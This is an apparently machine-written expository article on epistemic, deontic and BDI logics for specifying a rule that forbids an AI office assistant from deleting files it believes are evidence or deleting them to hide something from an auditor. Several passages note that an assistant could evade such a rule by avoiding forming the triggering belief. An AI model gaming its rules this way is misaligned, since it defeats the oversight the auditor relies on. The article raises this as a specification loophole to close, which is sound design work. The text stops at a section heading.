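# Formal logics for specifying an AI agent's beliefs, intentions and prohibitions

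## What a rule about beliefs, intentions and prohibitions has to say

Formal logics of belief, intention and obligation are symbolic languages for describing what an agent takes to be true, what it means to bring about, and what it may or may not do. Philosophers developed the foundations from the 1950s on. Computer scientists later used these logics to write specifications for software agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and act on them with some independence. A specification is a statement of what an agent must or must not do, precise enough that each run of the agent either meets it or breaks it.

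Singh, Rao and Georgeff, in *Formal Methods in DAI*, a survey of logic in distributed artificial intelligence, distinguish two uses of such a language. An agent may reason in it, or a designer may use it to reason about the agent, in which case the agent need not be capable of logical reasoning. Rules about belief and intention are mostly for the designer's use. Saying that a program "believes" something also doesn't have to imply that it has a mind. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, refer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

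### The rule and its parts

A company might give an AI office assistant with access to its files this rule: the assistant must not delete a file it believes to be evidence, and it must not delete any file in order to hide something from the auditor.

The forbidden act is deletion, which leaves a trace in the file system's log. The rule also has a condition on belief (the assistant believes the file is evidence) and a condition on intention (it deletes the file so that the auditor will not find something out), and the log records neither. The two conditions are independent. An assistant that wipes a ledger it believes to be evidence, but only to free disk space, breaks the clause about belief without intending to hide anything. If it removes a calendar entry so that the auditor won't learn of a meeting, it breaks the clause about intention, whether or not it believes the entry is evidence.

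Lawmakers have long written rules of this kind for people. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Falsifying Physical Evidence*, a person commits a felony if, "believing that" an official proceeding or investigation is pending or about to begin, they destroy a thing "with a purpose to impair" its availability there. This rule also combines belief, purpose and act, but unlike in the assistant's rule, the belief is about the proceeding rather than the thing. The prosecution must prove both the belief and the purpose, so the statute would not cover the disk-space case.

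The federal offence in the United States Code's *Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy* (2011) is knowingly destroying a record with intent to impede an investigation. The Ninth Circuit's *Obstruction of Justice*, a model jury instruction, splits this into two elements, the knowing destruction and the intent, and the government must prove both. It need not separately prove that the defendant believed a proceeding was under way, and the investigation may be only contemplated. The D.C. Council's *Tampering with physical evidence; penalty* covers a person "knowing or having reason to believe" that a proceeding has begun. It therefore covers someone who had good reason to believe this but didn't, whereas New Hampshire's law does not. Even careful drafters addressing nearly the same wrong choose different mental conditions, which make different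 people guilty.

### Two assistants, one deletion

Suppose two copies of the assistant, *a* and *b*, work in identical offices. Both receive a request to tidy a shared folder, and both delete file 17 at the same moment with the same command. However, *a* believes that file 17 is evidence, while *b* believes that it is an outdated price list. Only *a* has broken the rule, but someone comparing the two logs could not tell which assistant had broken it.

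Adding the facts about the file does not fix this. If file 17 is actually a price list in both offices, no evidence has been lost, but *a* has still deleted a file it believed to be evidence. If instead file 17 is evidence and *b* sincerely believes it is a price list, *b* has deleted evidence without breaching the clause about belief. Unlike "Do not delete evidence", which is a rule about files, the office assistant's rule is partly about the assistant.

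A company could instead use a rule that mentions only outward behaviour, such as "delete nothing the auditor has asked for". This is easier to enforce and may often be the better engineering choice, but it is a different rule. It allows an agent to delete evidence the auditor has not yet asked for, and it prevents the agent from deleting an accidental duplicate of a requested file. Stating the original rule requires a language that can express belief and intention.

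### Possible worlds

The usual way to give a statement about belief a definite truth value is to use possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could be, complete at least about the matters the specifier has chosen to include. An agent that is unsure whether something is true leaves open some worlds where it is true and some where it is false. In a 1969 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka described attributing any attitude like belief as dividing all possible worlds into those in accordance with it and those incompatible with it. He called this assumption slightly oversimplified.

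The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the standard formal version, the Kripke model. It consists of a set of worlds, a valuation (a list of which simple statements are true in which worlds), and an accessibility relation, which one can draw as arrows between worlds. For belief, an arrow from world *w* to world *v* means that *v* is compatible with everything the agent believes in *w*. The truth condition is then short:

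B φ is true in *w* if and only if φ is true in every world that an arrow from *w* reaches.

Here B is the belief operator and φ stands for any statement. Three worlds are enough to model the case of file 17. Let *e* be the statement that file 17 is evidence, and *s* the statement that a spare copy exists on the backup server.

| World | *e*: file 17 is evidence | *s*: a spare copy exists |
|---|---|---|
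| w1 (the actual world) | false | true |
| w2 | true | true |
| w3 | true | false |

Assistant *a*'s arrows run from each of the three worlds to w2 and w3, and to no others. B *e* is true in w1 if *e* is true in every world that the arrows from w1 reach. Those worlds are w2 and w3, and *e* is true in both, so B *e* is true in w1. Assistant *a* therefore believes in w1 that file 17 is evidence, although *e* is false there. B *s* is false in w1 because *s* is false in w3, and B ¬*s* (with ¬ for "not") is false because *s* is true in w2, so assistant *a* has no opinion on whether there is a spare copy.

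Formulas can also nest. B B *e* means that the assistant believes that it believes *e*. This is true in w1 if B *e* is true in both w2 and w3. Arrows from w2 and w3 lead only to w2 and w3, where *e* holds, so B *e* is true in both, and B B *e* is true in w1.

Assistant *b* has the same table, but the only arrow from w1 leads back to w1. Since *e* is false at w1, B *e* is false there and B ¬*e* is true. The actual world is the same for both assistants, so only the arrows determine which one breaks the rule and which one keeps it.

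Knowledge is defined in the same way as belief, but with stricter conditions on the arrows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking but cannot see the yard, where there may also be a silent dog. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe cannot tell this world from the one with both animals, so she knows that there is a hen but does not know whether there is a dog. She can never tell a world apart from itself, so every world has an arrow to itself, and whatever she knows is therefore true. Assistant *a* has no arrow from w1 to itself, so its belief can be false there. If the rule used "knows" instead of "believes", *a* would not break it, because the price list is not evidence and so *a* cannot know that it is.

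### Operators, quantifiers and scope

Five operators, which are symbols placed before a formula, are enough to express the office assistant's rule. B, K, I and O each have their own relation between worlds, and F uses the same relation as O. In the examples, *f* is the name of a file.

- B Evidence(*f*): the assistant believes that *f* is evidence.
- K Evidence(*f*): the assistant knows that *f* is evidence.
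- I ¬Sees(auditor, *f*): the assistant intends that the auditor not see *f*. In the simplest treatment this is true when the auditor does not see *f* in any world that fits the assistant's intentions.
- O Keep(*f*): it is obligatory that the assistant keep *f*. On the reading that Føllesdal and Hilpinen (1971), in *Deontic logic*, describe, this is true when the assistant keeps *f* in all ideal alternatives to the actual world, meaning those in which everything is as it ought to be.
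- F Delete(*f*): it is forbidden that the assistant delete *f*. This amounts to O ¬Delete(*f*).

Where several agents are involved, a subscript on B, K or I shows whose attitude it is.

Quantifiers make a rule general. The formula ∀*x* (Ledger(*x*) → Evidence(*x*)) means that every ledger is evidence, and ∃*x* Evidence(*x*) means that at least one thing is. A logic with both quantifiers and operators is a first-order modal logic, and the assistant's rule needs one, because it is about every file, including files that nobody has created yet. A first attempt at the clause about belief might run:

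∀*x* ((File(*x*) ∧ B Evidence(*x*)) → F Delete(*x*))

The formula means that for every *x*, if *x* is a file and the assistant believes that *x* is evidence, then deleting *x* is forbidden. The arrow in the formula calls for some caution because, as Singh and colleagues point out, logicians count "if p then q" as true whenever p is false, regardless of q. If an assistant never forms a belief about what is evidence, the condition never holds, so the assistant satisfies the formula whatever it deletes. A company might accept that, or it might use something like the D.C. wording.

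The scope of an operator is the part of the formula it applies to, and a small change in scope can change whether an agent has broken a rule. Suppose an assistant *c* has arrows from w1 to w1 and w2. File 17 is not evidence in w1 but is evidence in w2, so *c* is undecided. Then ¬B *e* (*c* does not believe that the file is evidence) is true, but B ¬*e* (*c* believes that the file is not evidence) is false. A rule that permits deletion wherever ¬B *e* holds lets *c* delete file 17, while a rule that permits deletion only where B ¬*e* holds does not. The two conditions sound similar in English, and "unless it thinks the file is evidence" can be taken to mean either.

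The order of the quantifier and the belief operator also affects what a rule means. The formula B ∃*x* Evidence(*x*) is true if the assistant believes there is evidence in the folder, even if it doesn't know which file that is. The formula ∃*x* B Evidence(*x*) is true only if there is a particular file that the assistant believes is evidence.

### Where the logics come from

Medieval logicians studied inferences about knowledge; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Ralph Strode's general system of rules from 1387. The modern subject began with the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who in 1951 published a formal treatment of knowledge and the founding paper on the logic of obligation. Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) added an interpretation of knowledge and belief in terms of possible worlds.

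In von Wright's *Deontic Logic* (reprinted as von Wright, 1957), permission is the only undefined notion. An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and obligatory if its negation is forbidden. Von Wright also noticed that two acts may each be permitted while their combination is not. For example, a person may promise a gift, and may choose not to give one, but may not promise a gift and then not give it. The office assistant's rule is similar, since deleting a file is usually harmless, and so is believing that a file is evidence, but the rule forbids deleting a file while believing it is evidence. Von Wright's operators apply to names of kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, while later ones apply to statements, and this difference still matters to anyone writing a prohibition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL*, it means that an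 obligation about an obligation is not a grammatical formula in the 1951 system.

Logics of intention came last. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, argued against reducing intention to belief and desire. On his account, an intention is a commitment that controls the agent's conduct, resists reconsideration and shapes further planning. Bratman gave no formal semantics, but Meyer and colleagues recount that two teams supplied one at about the same time, Philip Cohen with Hector Levesque, and Anand Rao with Michael Georgeff. The resulting logics are called BDI logics, for belief, desire and intention, and they usually include time. Cohen and Levesque defined intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action, whereas Rao and Georgeff gave it its own operator. Obligation is not among the attitudes in the name, but later systems such as the deontic cognitive event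 calculus (DCEC), built for machine ethics, have operators for belief, knowledge, intention and obligation in one language.

### The choices a specifier has to make

Formalising the assistant's rule starts with belief, because much of the rest depends on it. The person formalising it must decide which arrows the belief relation may have, whether believing requires certainty, and whether failing to draw an obvious conclusion is an excuse. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the worlds an agent prefers must be among those compatible with its beliefs, so an error about belief carries over into intention.

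A rule also has to fix what its names and variables refer to. If file 17 is the ledger the auditor asked for, an assistant that doesn't know this can believe that the ledger is evidence without believing that file 17 is. The formula has to specify which description the belief uses, and whether *x* refers to the same file in the actual world and in the worlds consistent with the assistant's beliefs.

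The specifier may take the intention operator as basic or define it from other notions. The words "in order to" mean that the agent acts because of an intention, not just that it has one. An assistant may intend to keep something from the auditor and delete a temporary file for an unrelated reason, such as a full disk.

The prohibition operator F may apply to a kind of act or to a statement, and the specifier also has to decide what the assistant must do after it has deleted something it should have kept. The rule can then forbid deletion when the assistant has a certain belief, as in the formula above, or forbid the combination of deleting and believing. An assistant could comply with a ban on the combination by arranging not to have the belief.

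The last step is the comparison with a real agent. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* (Mascardi, Martelli and Sterling, 2003) describes model checking, the procedure for determining whether a formula is true in a given model. With three worlds and a few arrows, this takes a minute by hand. But the arrows for assistants *a*, *b* and *c* were stipulated. For an assistant working in a real office, someone has to establish which worlds its beliefs leave open, and the deletion log doesn't show this.

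## Choosing what "believes" means

The truth condition for B leaves open which arrows an agent may have and whether arrows are the right way to describe its beliefs.

### Knowledge or belief

Logicians often describe knowledge with a system called S5 and belief with one called KD45. The two systems have most of their principles in common. Written for B, these are:

- Necessitation: if φ is a theorem of the logic, so is B φ. The agent believes every logical truth.
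- Axiom K (no relation to the operator K): B(φ → ψ) → (B φ → B ψ). If the agent believes that φ implies ψ, and believes φ, then it believes ψ.
- Axiom 4, positive introspection: B φ → B B φ. If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- Axiom 5, negative introspection: ¬B φ → B ¬B φ. If the agent doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't.

S5 has the same principles with K in place of B, and adds axiom T, K φ → φ, so whatever the agent knows is true. KD45 replaces T with the weaker axiom D, B φ → ¬B ¬φ, so the agent never believes both a statement and its negation.

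Each axiom corresponds to a condition on the arrows. As Meyer and colleagues set out, axiom D requires at least one arrow from every world. Axiom 4 requires that if arrows lead from *w* to *u* and from *u* to *v*, an arrow also leads from *w* to *v*. Axiom 5 requires that if arrows lead from *w* to both *u* and *v*, an arrow also leads from *u* to *v*. Assistant *a*, whose arrows all run to w2 and w3, meets these conditions, so it is a KD45 believer even though it is wrong about file 17.

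With K in place of B, the clause about belief becomes:

∀*x* ((File(*x*) ∧ K Evidence(*x*)) → F Delete(*x*))

Because of axiom T, this version exempts every mistaken agent, not only assistant *a*, however bad its motives. An assistant that tries to wipe the incriminating ledger but wipes a price list by mistake does not violate it. That is acceptable if the company cares only about losing evidence. If the company wants an assistant that doesn't try to destroy evidence, it needs B.

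S5 also fits mistaken agents badly. Assistant *a* is certain that file 17 is evidence, but it isn't, so *a* doesn't know that it is. By axiom 5, *a* must then know that it doesn't know this, despite its certainty. The problem gets worse if a specifier combines both operators in one language and adds two natural links: whatever an agent knows it also believes, and whatever it believes it believes that it knows. Assistant *a* then believes both that it doesn't know *e* (by axiom 5 and the first link) and that it does (by the second link). Axiom D rules this out, so no agent in the combined system can have a false belief. Dropping axiom 5 for knowledge removes the conflict.

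Introspection is useful for belief. Suppose the assistant believes that file 17 is evidence, and also believes the rule. By axiom 4, it believes that it believes file 17 is evidence, so by axiom K it believes that deleting the file is forbidden. It is therefore in a position to notice if it breaks the clause.

### Believing whatever follows

Necessitation and axiom K together imply logical omniscience, meaning that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. If γ follows from the agent's beliefs σ₁, …, σₙ, then σ₁ → (σ₂ → … (σₙ → γ)) is a theorem, and by necessitation the agent believes it. Each use of axiom K removes one premise, so *n* uses leave B γ.

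Suppose the assistant has read 40 log entries over several months. The first records that the auditor requested a document called draft 1, which makes draft 1 evidence. Each of the other 39 records that someone copied the latest draft, and the last copy is file 17. The office counts any copy of evidence as evidence. If *q*ₖ means that the *k*-th document in the chain is evidence, the assistant believes *q*₁, *q*₁ → *q*₂, and so on up to *q*₃₉ → *q*₄₀, where *q*₄₀ means that file 17 is evidence. It has never combined these entries. But B *q*₁ and B(*q*₁ → *q*₂) give B *q*₂ by axiom K, and 39 such steps give B *q*₄₀. If the assistant now deletes file 17 to free disk space, it has deleted a file it believes to be evidence.

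Axiom K would give the same verdict if the steps were hard, though some people will find it fair for 39 easy steps, which a computer can easily manage. In many encryption schemes, the public key and the encrypted text together determine the message, but nobody can work it out from them in a reasonable time. A logically omniscient assistant that has both, and believes the relevant mathematics, already has a correct belief about the message's actual contents. If the message is a ledger the auditor has requested, the assistant already believes that too.

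Closure under consequence fairly describes some agents. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues) defines GOAL, a programming language in which an agent keeps a database of sentences called a belief base. B φ is true exactly when φ follows from the sentences in the base, and the agent selects its actions by testing such conditions. If a GOAL assistant tests whether it believes that file 17 is evidence, the answer is yes, because evaluating the test means working out what the 40 entries imply. The assistant therefore can't use the excuse that it never put the entries together, though an agent that stores them and acts without making the inference could.

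### Listing beliefs and computing the rest

Hector Levesque distinguished what an agent actively holds to be true, its explicit beliefs, from whatever follows from these, its implicit beliefs. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, turns this distinction into a semantics. The complaint behind it is that a Kripke model takes the arrows as given, with no account of where they come from. In Lorini's semantics the specifier writes down a list of formulas for each agent, its belief base, and computes the arrows from the list:

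1. A state consists of every agent's belief base together with the set of simple statements that are actually true.
2. An agent explicitly believes α, written E α, if and only if α is in its base.
3. An arrow leads from one state to another if and only if every formula in the agent's base at the first state is true at the second.
4. An agent implicitly believes φ if and only if φ is true in every state that its arrows reach. Lorini writes this with the letter I, which here stands for intention, so B will do for implicit belief.

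For the assistant with the log, the base contains the 40 formulas from *q*₁ to *q*₃₉ → *q*₄₀. Since *q*₄₀ is not among them, E *q*₄₀ is false. But *q*₄₀ is true in every state where all 40 formulas are true, so B *q*₄₀ is true. The specifier can now use either operator in the rule.

The arrows reach only states that fit the agents' common ground, the information they all take for granted. *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures* (2019) describes implicit belief as what an agent can deduce from its private base and the common ground together. If the company puts "whatever the auditor requests is evidence" in the common ground, an assistant whose base contains only "the auditor requested file 17" implicitly believes that file 17 is evidence. The company can therefore decide which background facts no assistant may claim not to know.

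One drawback of explicit belief is that it depends on wording. If the base contains only the single formula "file 17 is evidence and file 18 is evidence", the assistant doesn't explicitly believe that file 17 is evidence, because the base doesn't contain that shorter formula. The same is true if the base has the file under another name. A rule written with E therefore needs a convention about the form in which an assistant stores its beliefs, or trivial differences will decide which assistants break the rule.

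Some properties of KD45 also fail to hold unless the specifier adds them back. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) leaves out introspection, but notes that it can be restored by allowing arrows only to states where the agent has the same belief base. The paper also doesn't require the belief base to be consistent, so an agent that believes α and α → β and then learns ¬β will implicitly believe everything.

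Testing for an explicit belief only requires looking through a list, but testing for an implicit one can be hard. De Lima and colleagues prove that model checking in their framework is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly a very long time. In their experiments, however, a program running on a laptop took 5.67 seconds to check a formula about 60 agents, each with four formulas in its base. The corresponding set of states has 2¹⁰⁸⁰ members, so a program that had to build the Kripke model first could never finish. But the example is small and regular, so it provides little evidence about how the program would handle an assistant with a million log entries. These languages also have no quantifiers over things, so the clause "for every file" has to be written as a separate formula for each file.

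Showing that an assistant did not implicitly believe that file 17 was evidence also takes more than reading a few entries. Someone has to show that nothing in the entire belief base, alone or in combination, implies that it was. *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (2023) adds an operator for what an agent believes at most, which lets a specifier state such a limit. The paper identifies the agent's internal state with its belief base, so the approach presupposes a base that someone can read, and not every agent has one.

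### Beliefs as sentences

The operator B applies to a formula. The alternative is a predicate, Bel, that applies to the name of a sentence, just as Evidence applies to the name of a file. If ⟨φ⟩ is the name of φ, then B φ becomes Bel⟨φ⟩.

What this buys is the ability to quantify over beliefs. Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, gives the example of an agent that has some false belief:

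∃*x* (Bel(*x*) ∧ ¬True(*x*))

A company might want the assistant to tell the auditor everything it believes about a requested file before deleting any copy. That rule needs a variable that ranges over beliefs. The operator language has variables for files but none for the sentences the assistant believes, so whoever writes the rule would have to list the beliefs one by one.

The trouble is that a language able to talk about its own sentences can usually produce a sentence about itself. Ordinary arithmetic is enough, because sentences can have numbers as names. By a result called the diagonal lemma, for any property that the language can express there is a sentence that is provably equivalent to the claim that this very sentence has the property. Richard Montague used this in 1963 to show that a knowledge predicate with quite modest properties leads to contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia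 of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) states the theorem for "knowable", to avoid having to mention particular agents and times. Its assumptions are:

- A1: K⟨φ⟩ → φ. What is knowable is true.
- A2: K⟨K⟨φ⟩ → φ⟩. A1 is itself knowable.
- A3: K⟨φ⟩ for every theorem φ of arithmetic, including theorems that contain the predicate K.
- A4: K⟨φ → ψ⟩ → (K⟨φ⟩ → K⟨ψ⟩). What is knowable is closed under consequence.

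All four have counterparts in S5. A1 is axiom T, A4 is axiom K, and necessitation does the work of A2 and A3. Now let λ be a sentence that is provably equivalent to ¬K⟨λ⟩, so that λ amounts to "this sentence is not knowable". The derivation is short:

1. K⟨λ⟩ → λ, by A1.
2. λ → ¬K⟨λ⟩, by the choice of λ.
3. ¬K⟨λ⟩, because by steps 1 and 2 K⟨λ⟩ would imply its own negation.
4. λ, from step 3 and the choice of λ.
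5. K⟨λ⟩. Steps 1 to 4 used only A1, logic and the equivalence that defines λ. A2 and A3 make all of these knowable, and A4 makes their consequence λ knowable as well.
6. Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other.

Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that belief has a similar problem, even though beliefs can be false and A1 has no counterpart in KD45. Suppose an agent's beliefs are closed under consequence and include the truths of logic. Suppose also that the agent believes that it believes what it does, and that it believes each instance of Bel⟨φ⟩ → φ, in effect trusting its own beliefs. If such an agent also believes Robinson's arithmetic, a theory with just seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, then it believes everything. Let β be a sentence equivalent to ¬Bel⟨β⟩. Repeating steps 1 to 4 inside the agent's beliefs shows that it believes both ¬Bel⟨β⟩ and β. Since it believes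 β, it also believes Bel⟨β⟩ by positive introspection. Its beliefs are then contradictory, so by closure they include every sentence.

KD45 already implies the assumption about trust, so a specifier can't reject that assumption and keep KD45. If the agent believes φ, then it believes the weaker statement B φ → φ. If it doesn't believe φ, then by axiom 5 it believes ¬B φ, and B φ → φ follows from that. A belief predicate therefore can't have the properties of KD45, at least for an agent that can do elementary arithmetic.

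At least one of the assumptions behind the paradox has to be given up or restricted, and there is no agreement on which. *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria* (de Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi, 2023) reports that the principle that knowledge implies truth is accepted, while closure under consequence and the rules about which sentences the language may contain remain in dispute. One solution is to keep all the principles but apply them only to some sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such class, the "regular" sentences, which are the translations of formulas from first-order modal logic. The principles then never apply to λ, but they establish no more about the predicate than modal logic does about the operator.

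Another way is to sort beliefs into levels, with beliefs about the world at the bottom and beliefs about beliefs above them. This also excludes harmless cases, such as when the assistant believes that all the auditor's beliefs about the folder are true and the auditor believes that most of the assistant's are false. Each of these two beliefs would have to be on a higher level than the other, which is impossible.

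Keeping belief as an operator avoids the contradiction, because the usual modal languages cannot construct λ. Perlis argues that the operator itself is not what prevents the contradiction, since the inconsistencies return if a modal language has equally powerful means of substituting expressions into its own formulas. That seems right, so anyone who extends an operator language to recover the missing rules has to check for paradox again.

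Belief bases suggest a simpler compromise. If Bel(*x*) means only that *x* is on the assistant's list of explicit beliefs, it has no closure property, and neither theorem applies. The sentence "this sentence is not on the list" is then true or false depending on whether the list contains it. The rule about telling the auditor everything can use this predicate if the company accepts reports of explicit beliefs only.

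### What a prohibition needs

In the clause about belief, B Evidence(*x*) is the condition that triggers a prohibition. Any principle that adds to what the assistant counts as believing can add forbidden deletions and can never remove one. The three candidate conditions give different results for two assistants, the second of which knows all 40 log entries:

| Condition in the rule | File 17 is a price list, but the assistant has listed it as evidence | File 17 is evidence, but this only follows from the 40 entries |
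|---|---|---|
| Knows (S5) | not forbidden | forbidden |
| Explicitly believes | forbidden | not forbidden |
| Implicitly believes | forbidden | forbidden |

Implicit belief is the most cautious choice, which suits deletion, since keeping a file too long usually does little harm and a deleted file may be gone for good. It also closes a loophole in rules about explicit belief, which an assistant can comply with by not drawing the conclusion that would trigger the prohibition. The objection is that an assistant can't follow a rule whose condition it can't work out, as in the case of the encrypted ledger. Explicit belief is fairer when the rule is meant to assign blame. A company could also base the prohibition on explicit belief and separately require the assistant to search the log for a connection to the auditor's requests before deleting anything, with a limit on how long it must search.

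This caution depends on where the belief appears in the rule. Suppose the company instead permits the assistant to delete a file if it believes that the file is not evidence. Strong closure now widens what is allowed. If a colleague's message contradicts something the assistant already believes about file 17, and the assistant just adds the message to its base, the base becomes inconsistent. The assistant then implicitly believes of every file both that it is evidence and that it is not, so the prohibition stops it from deleting any file, while the permission lets it delete all of them. Axiom D excludes such an agent from the model, but the assistant can still receive contradictory messages. De Lima and colleagues describe a way to revise the base when new information arrives, keeping only what belongs to every largest consistent part of it that includes the new information.

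The office assistant's rule doesn't force a choice between operator and predicate. It concerns one kind of belief, that a given file is evidence, and the operator can express that without risk of paradox. A company needs the predicate only for rules about everything the assistant believes.

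## Why a belief about a thing depends on how the thing is named

If an assistant doesn't know that two names refer to the same file, it can believe that the file is evidence under one name but not under the other. This easily happens in an office, where the same file may be "the ledger" in the accounts folder and "attachment 3" in an email.

Philosophers call a place in a sentence an opaque context if replacing a name there with another name for the same thing can change whether the sentence is true. Quotation is the plainest example. Cohen's lecture notes *Quine* (2008) use the sentence "'Tully was a Roman' is trochaic", which means that the quoted words alternate stressed and unstressed syllables. The sentence is true, but replacing "Tully" with "Cicero" makes it false, although Tully and Cicero were the same man. Belief seems to behave similarly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia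 of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem*, Gottlob Frege raised the essential problem in 1892, and W. V. Quine introduced it into modern discussion.

### Ralph and the man in the brown hat

The standard example comes from Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat under questionable circumstances, and suspects the man is a spy. Ralph has also once seen a grey-haired man at the beach, whom he vaguely knows as a pillar of the community and believes is not a spy. Ralph does not know that they are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Does Ralph believe that Ortcutt is a spy?

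Quine was interested in an ambiguity in sentences such as "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which has two readings:

- B ∃*x* Spy(*x*): Ralph believes that there are spies. Quine called this the notional sense.
- ∃*x* B Spy(*x*): there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy. Quine called this the relational sense.

Believing that someone is a spy can mean suspecting a particular person or, as with most people, just believing that there are spies. Wanting has the same ambiguity, since a person who wants a sloop may want a certain boat or just any sloop. Spanish can mark the difference with the mood of a verb. "Procuro un perro que habla" means that I am looking for a particular talking dog, while "que hable" means that any talking dog would do.

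A belief that some statement is true is now more commonly called *de dicto*, and a belief about a particular thing *de re*, but usage varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* distinguishes three criteria for calling a sentence *de re*: a variable inside the belief depends on a quantifier or name outside it, names of the same thing are interchangeable, or the sentence attributes a property directly to a thing. *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (2023) points out that some authors in logic use the terms only for the order of the quantifiers, with no names involved.

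In the relational formula, a quantifier outside B binds a variable inside it. Philosophers call this quantifying in. The clause about belief also quantifies in, because its "for every *x*" stands outside B Evidence(*x*). Quine argued that formulas that quantify into a belief make no sense, and if he was right, the clause does not specify anything.

### The argument against quantifying in

Salmon, in *Three Perspectives on Quantifying In*, sets out the premises that the argument needs. Slightly rearranged, they are:

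1. The formula ∃*x* B Spy(*x*) is true if and only if some person, however described, satisfies the open sentence "Ralph believes that *x* is a spy". The formula therefore makes sense only if the open sentence does.
2. If an open sentence makes sense, then a person satisfies it exactly when putting any name or description of that person in place of *x* gives a true sentence. Salmon calls a version of this premise Quine's Lemma.
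3. "The man in the brown hat" and "the man at the beach" both refer to Ortcutt.
4. Ralph believes that the man in the brown hat is a spy. He does not believe that the man at the beach is a spy.

By Quine's Lemma, Ortcutt both satisfies the open sentence, because of what Ralph believes about the man in the brown hat, and fails to satisfy it, because of what Ralph doesn't believe about the man at the beach. This is impossible, so neither the open sentence nor the formula makes sense.

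One could reject premise 1 and read ∃*x* as "there is some expression which, put in place of *x*, gives a true sentence", but Cohen explains why this reading is too weak. Suppose Ralph believes that no two spies are exactly the same height. He then believes that one spy is shorter than all the others, and that the shortest spy is a spy. Putting "the shortest spy" in place of *x* therefore gives a true sentence, so the formula is true even though Ralph may have nobody in mind.

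Quine supported premise 4 by saying that Ralph would sincerely deny the sentence "Ortcutt is a spy". Crawford (2008), in a paper also titled *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, observes that this argument assumes Ralph would not sincerely deny a sentence that expresses his own belief, and that Quine gave no reason for this. The assumption is plausible for Ralph but less safe for a software assistant, whose answers to questions may not match whatever guides its actions.

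Salmon rejects Quine's Lemma. The lemma can be proved for languages without operators such as "believes that", by starting with the simplest sentences and working up to longer ones. The proof fails once the language can express belief, because knowing when "the man at the beach is a spy" is true doesn't tell us when Ralph believes it. Salmon holds that Ortcutt satisfies the open sentence "Ralph believes that x is a spy", because Ralph suspects him under one description, even though "Ralph believes that the man at the beach is a spy" is false.

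This reply seems correct, but it does not explain what makes an open sentence about belief true of a person or a file. The philosopher David Kaplan's answer and the other repairs are all attempts to explain this.

### Moe and the knife

Papers on DCEC use a short derivation to argue that ordinary first-order logic is unsuitable for knowledge and belief. First-order logic has no operators like K, so knowledge has to be a predicate. In the example from *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017), the first three lines are premises about an agent *a* and a man called Moe:

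1. The agent knows that whoever owns the knife is the killer: K(*a*, Killer(owner(knife))).
2. It doesn't know that Moe is the killer: ¬K(*a*, Killer(Moe)).
3. The knife belongs to Moe: Moe = owner(knife).
4. Because of line 3, "Moe" can replace "owner(knife)" in line 1, which gives K(*a*, Killer(Moe)).
5. Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other.

Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems*, repeat the derivation using the manager of a team and its most responsible member as the example.

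Each step is valid if K is a first-order predicate applied directly to Killer(owner(knife)). But first-order predicates apply to things, so this expression must refer to a thing, presumably a proposition, and Killer must be a function from people to propositions. Since Moe is the owner of the knife, the function yields the same proposition for both descriptions. Lines 1 and 2 then mean that *a* knows this proposition and that *a* does not know it. Under this encoding, the three premises therefore contradict each other even before the substitution.

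The result is different if K applies to quoted sentences, as the predicate Bel did. Line 1 becomes K(*a*, ⟨Killer(owner(knife))⟩), and line 2 becomes ¬K(*a*, ⟨Killer(Moe)⟩). Reaching line 4 by substitution now requires the two quoted sentences to be identical, and they are not, because only one contains the word "knife". Line 3 is about a man and does not make the sentences identical, so the derivation fails at line 4. The premises are consistent, since they are all true if Moe owns the knife and *a* knows only the first sentence.

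If *a* also knows the sentence ⟨Moe = owner(knife)⟩, and its knowledge is closed under consequence, then line 4 follows after all. That is the right result, because *a* can then work out that Moe is the killer, and line 2 is false.

The derivation therefore rules out one way of encoding knowledge in first-order logic, but not quotation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite their earlier work for the claim that stronger first-order encodings also lead to inconsistency. Montague's theorem does show that a predicate applied to sentences can become inconsistent, but this results from self-reference and closure, not from the substitution of names.

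DCEC itself treats K and B as operators, and its theorem prover has a simple way of blocking line 4. Before it passes a problem to an ordinary first-order prover, it replaces each formula that begins with an operator with a single letter. Line 1 becomes *P* and line 2 becomes ¬*Q*, which leaves no name to substitute for. The office assistant's rule needs more than this because it has a variable inside B, and something has to determine which file that variable refers to.

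### One file under two names

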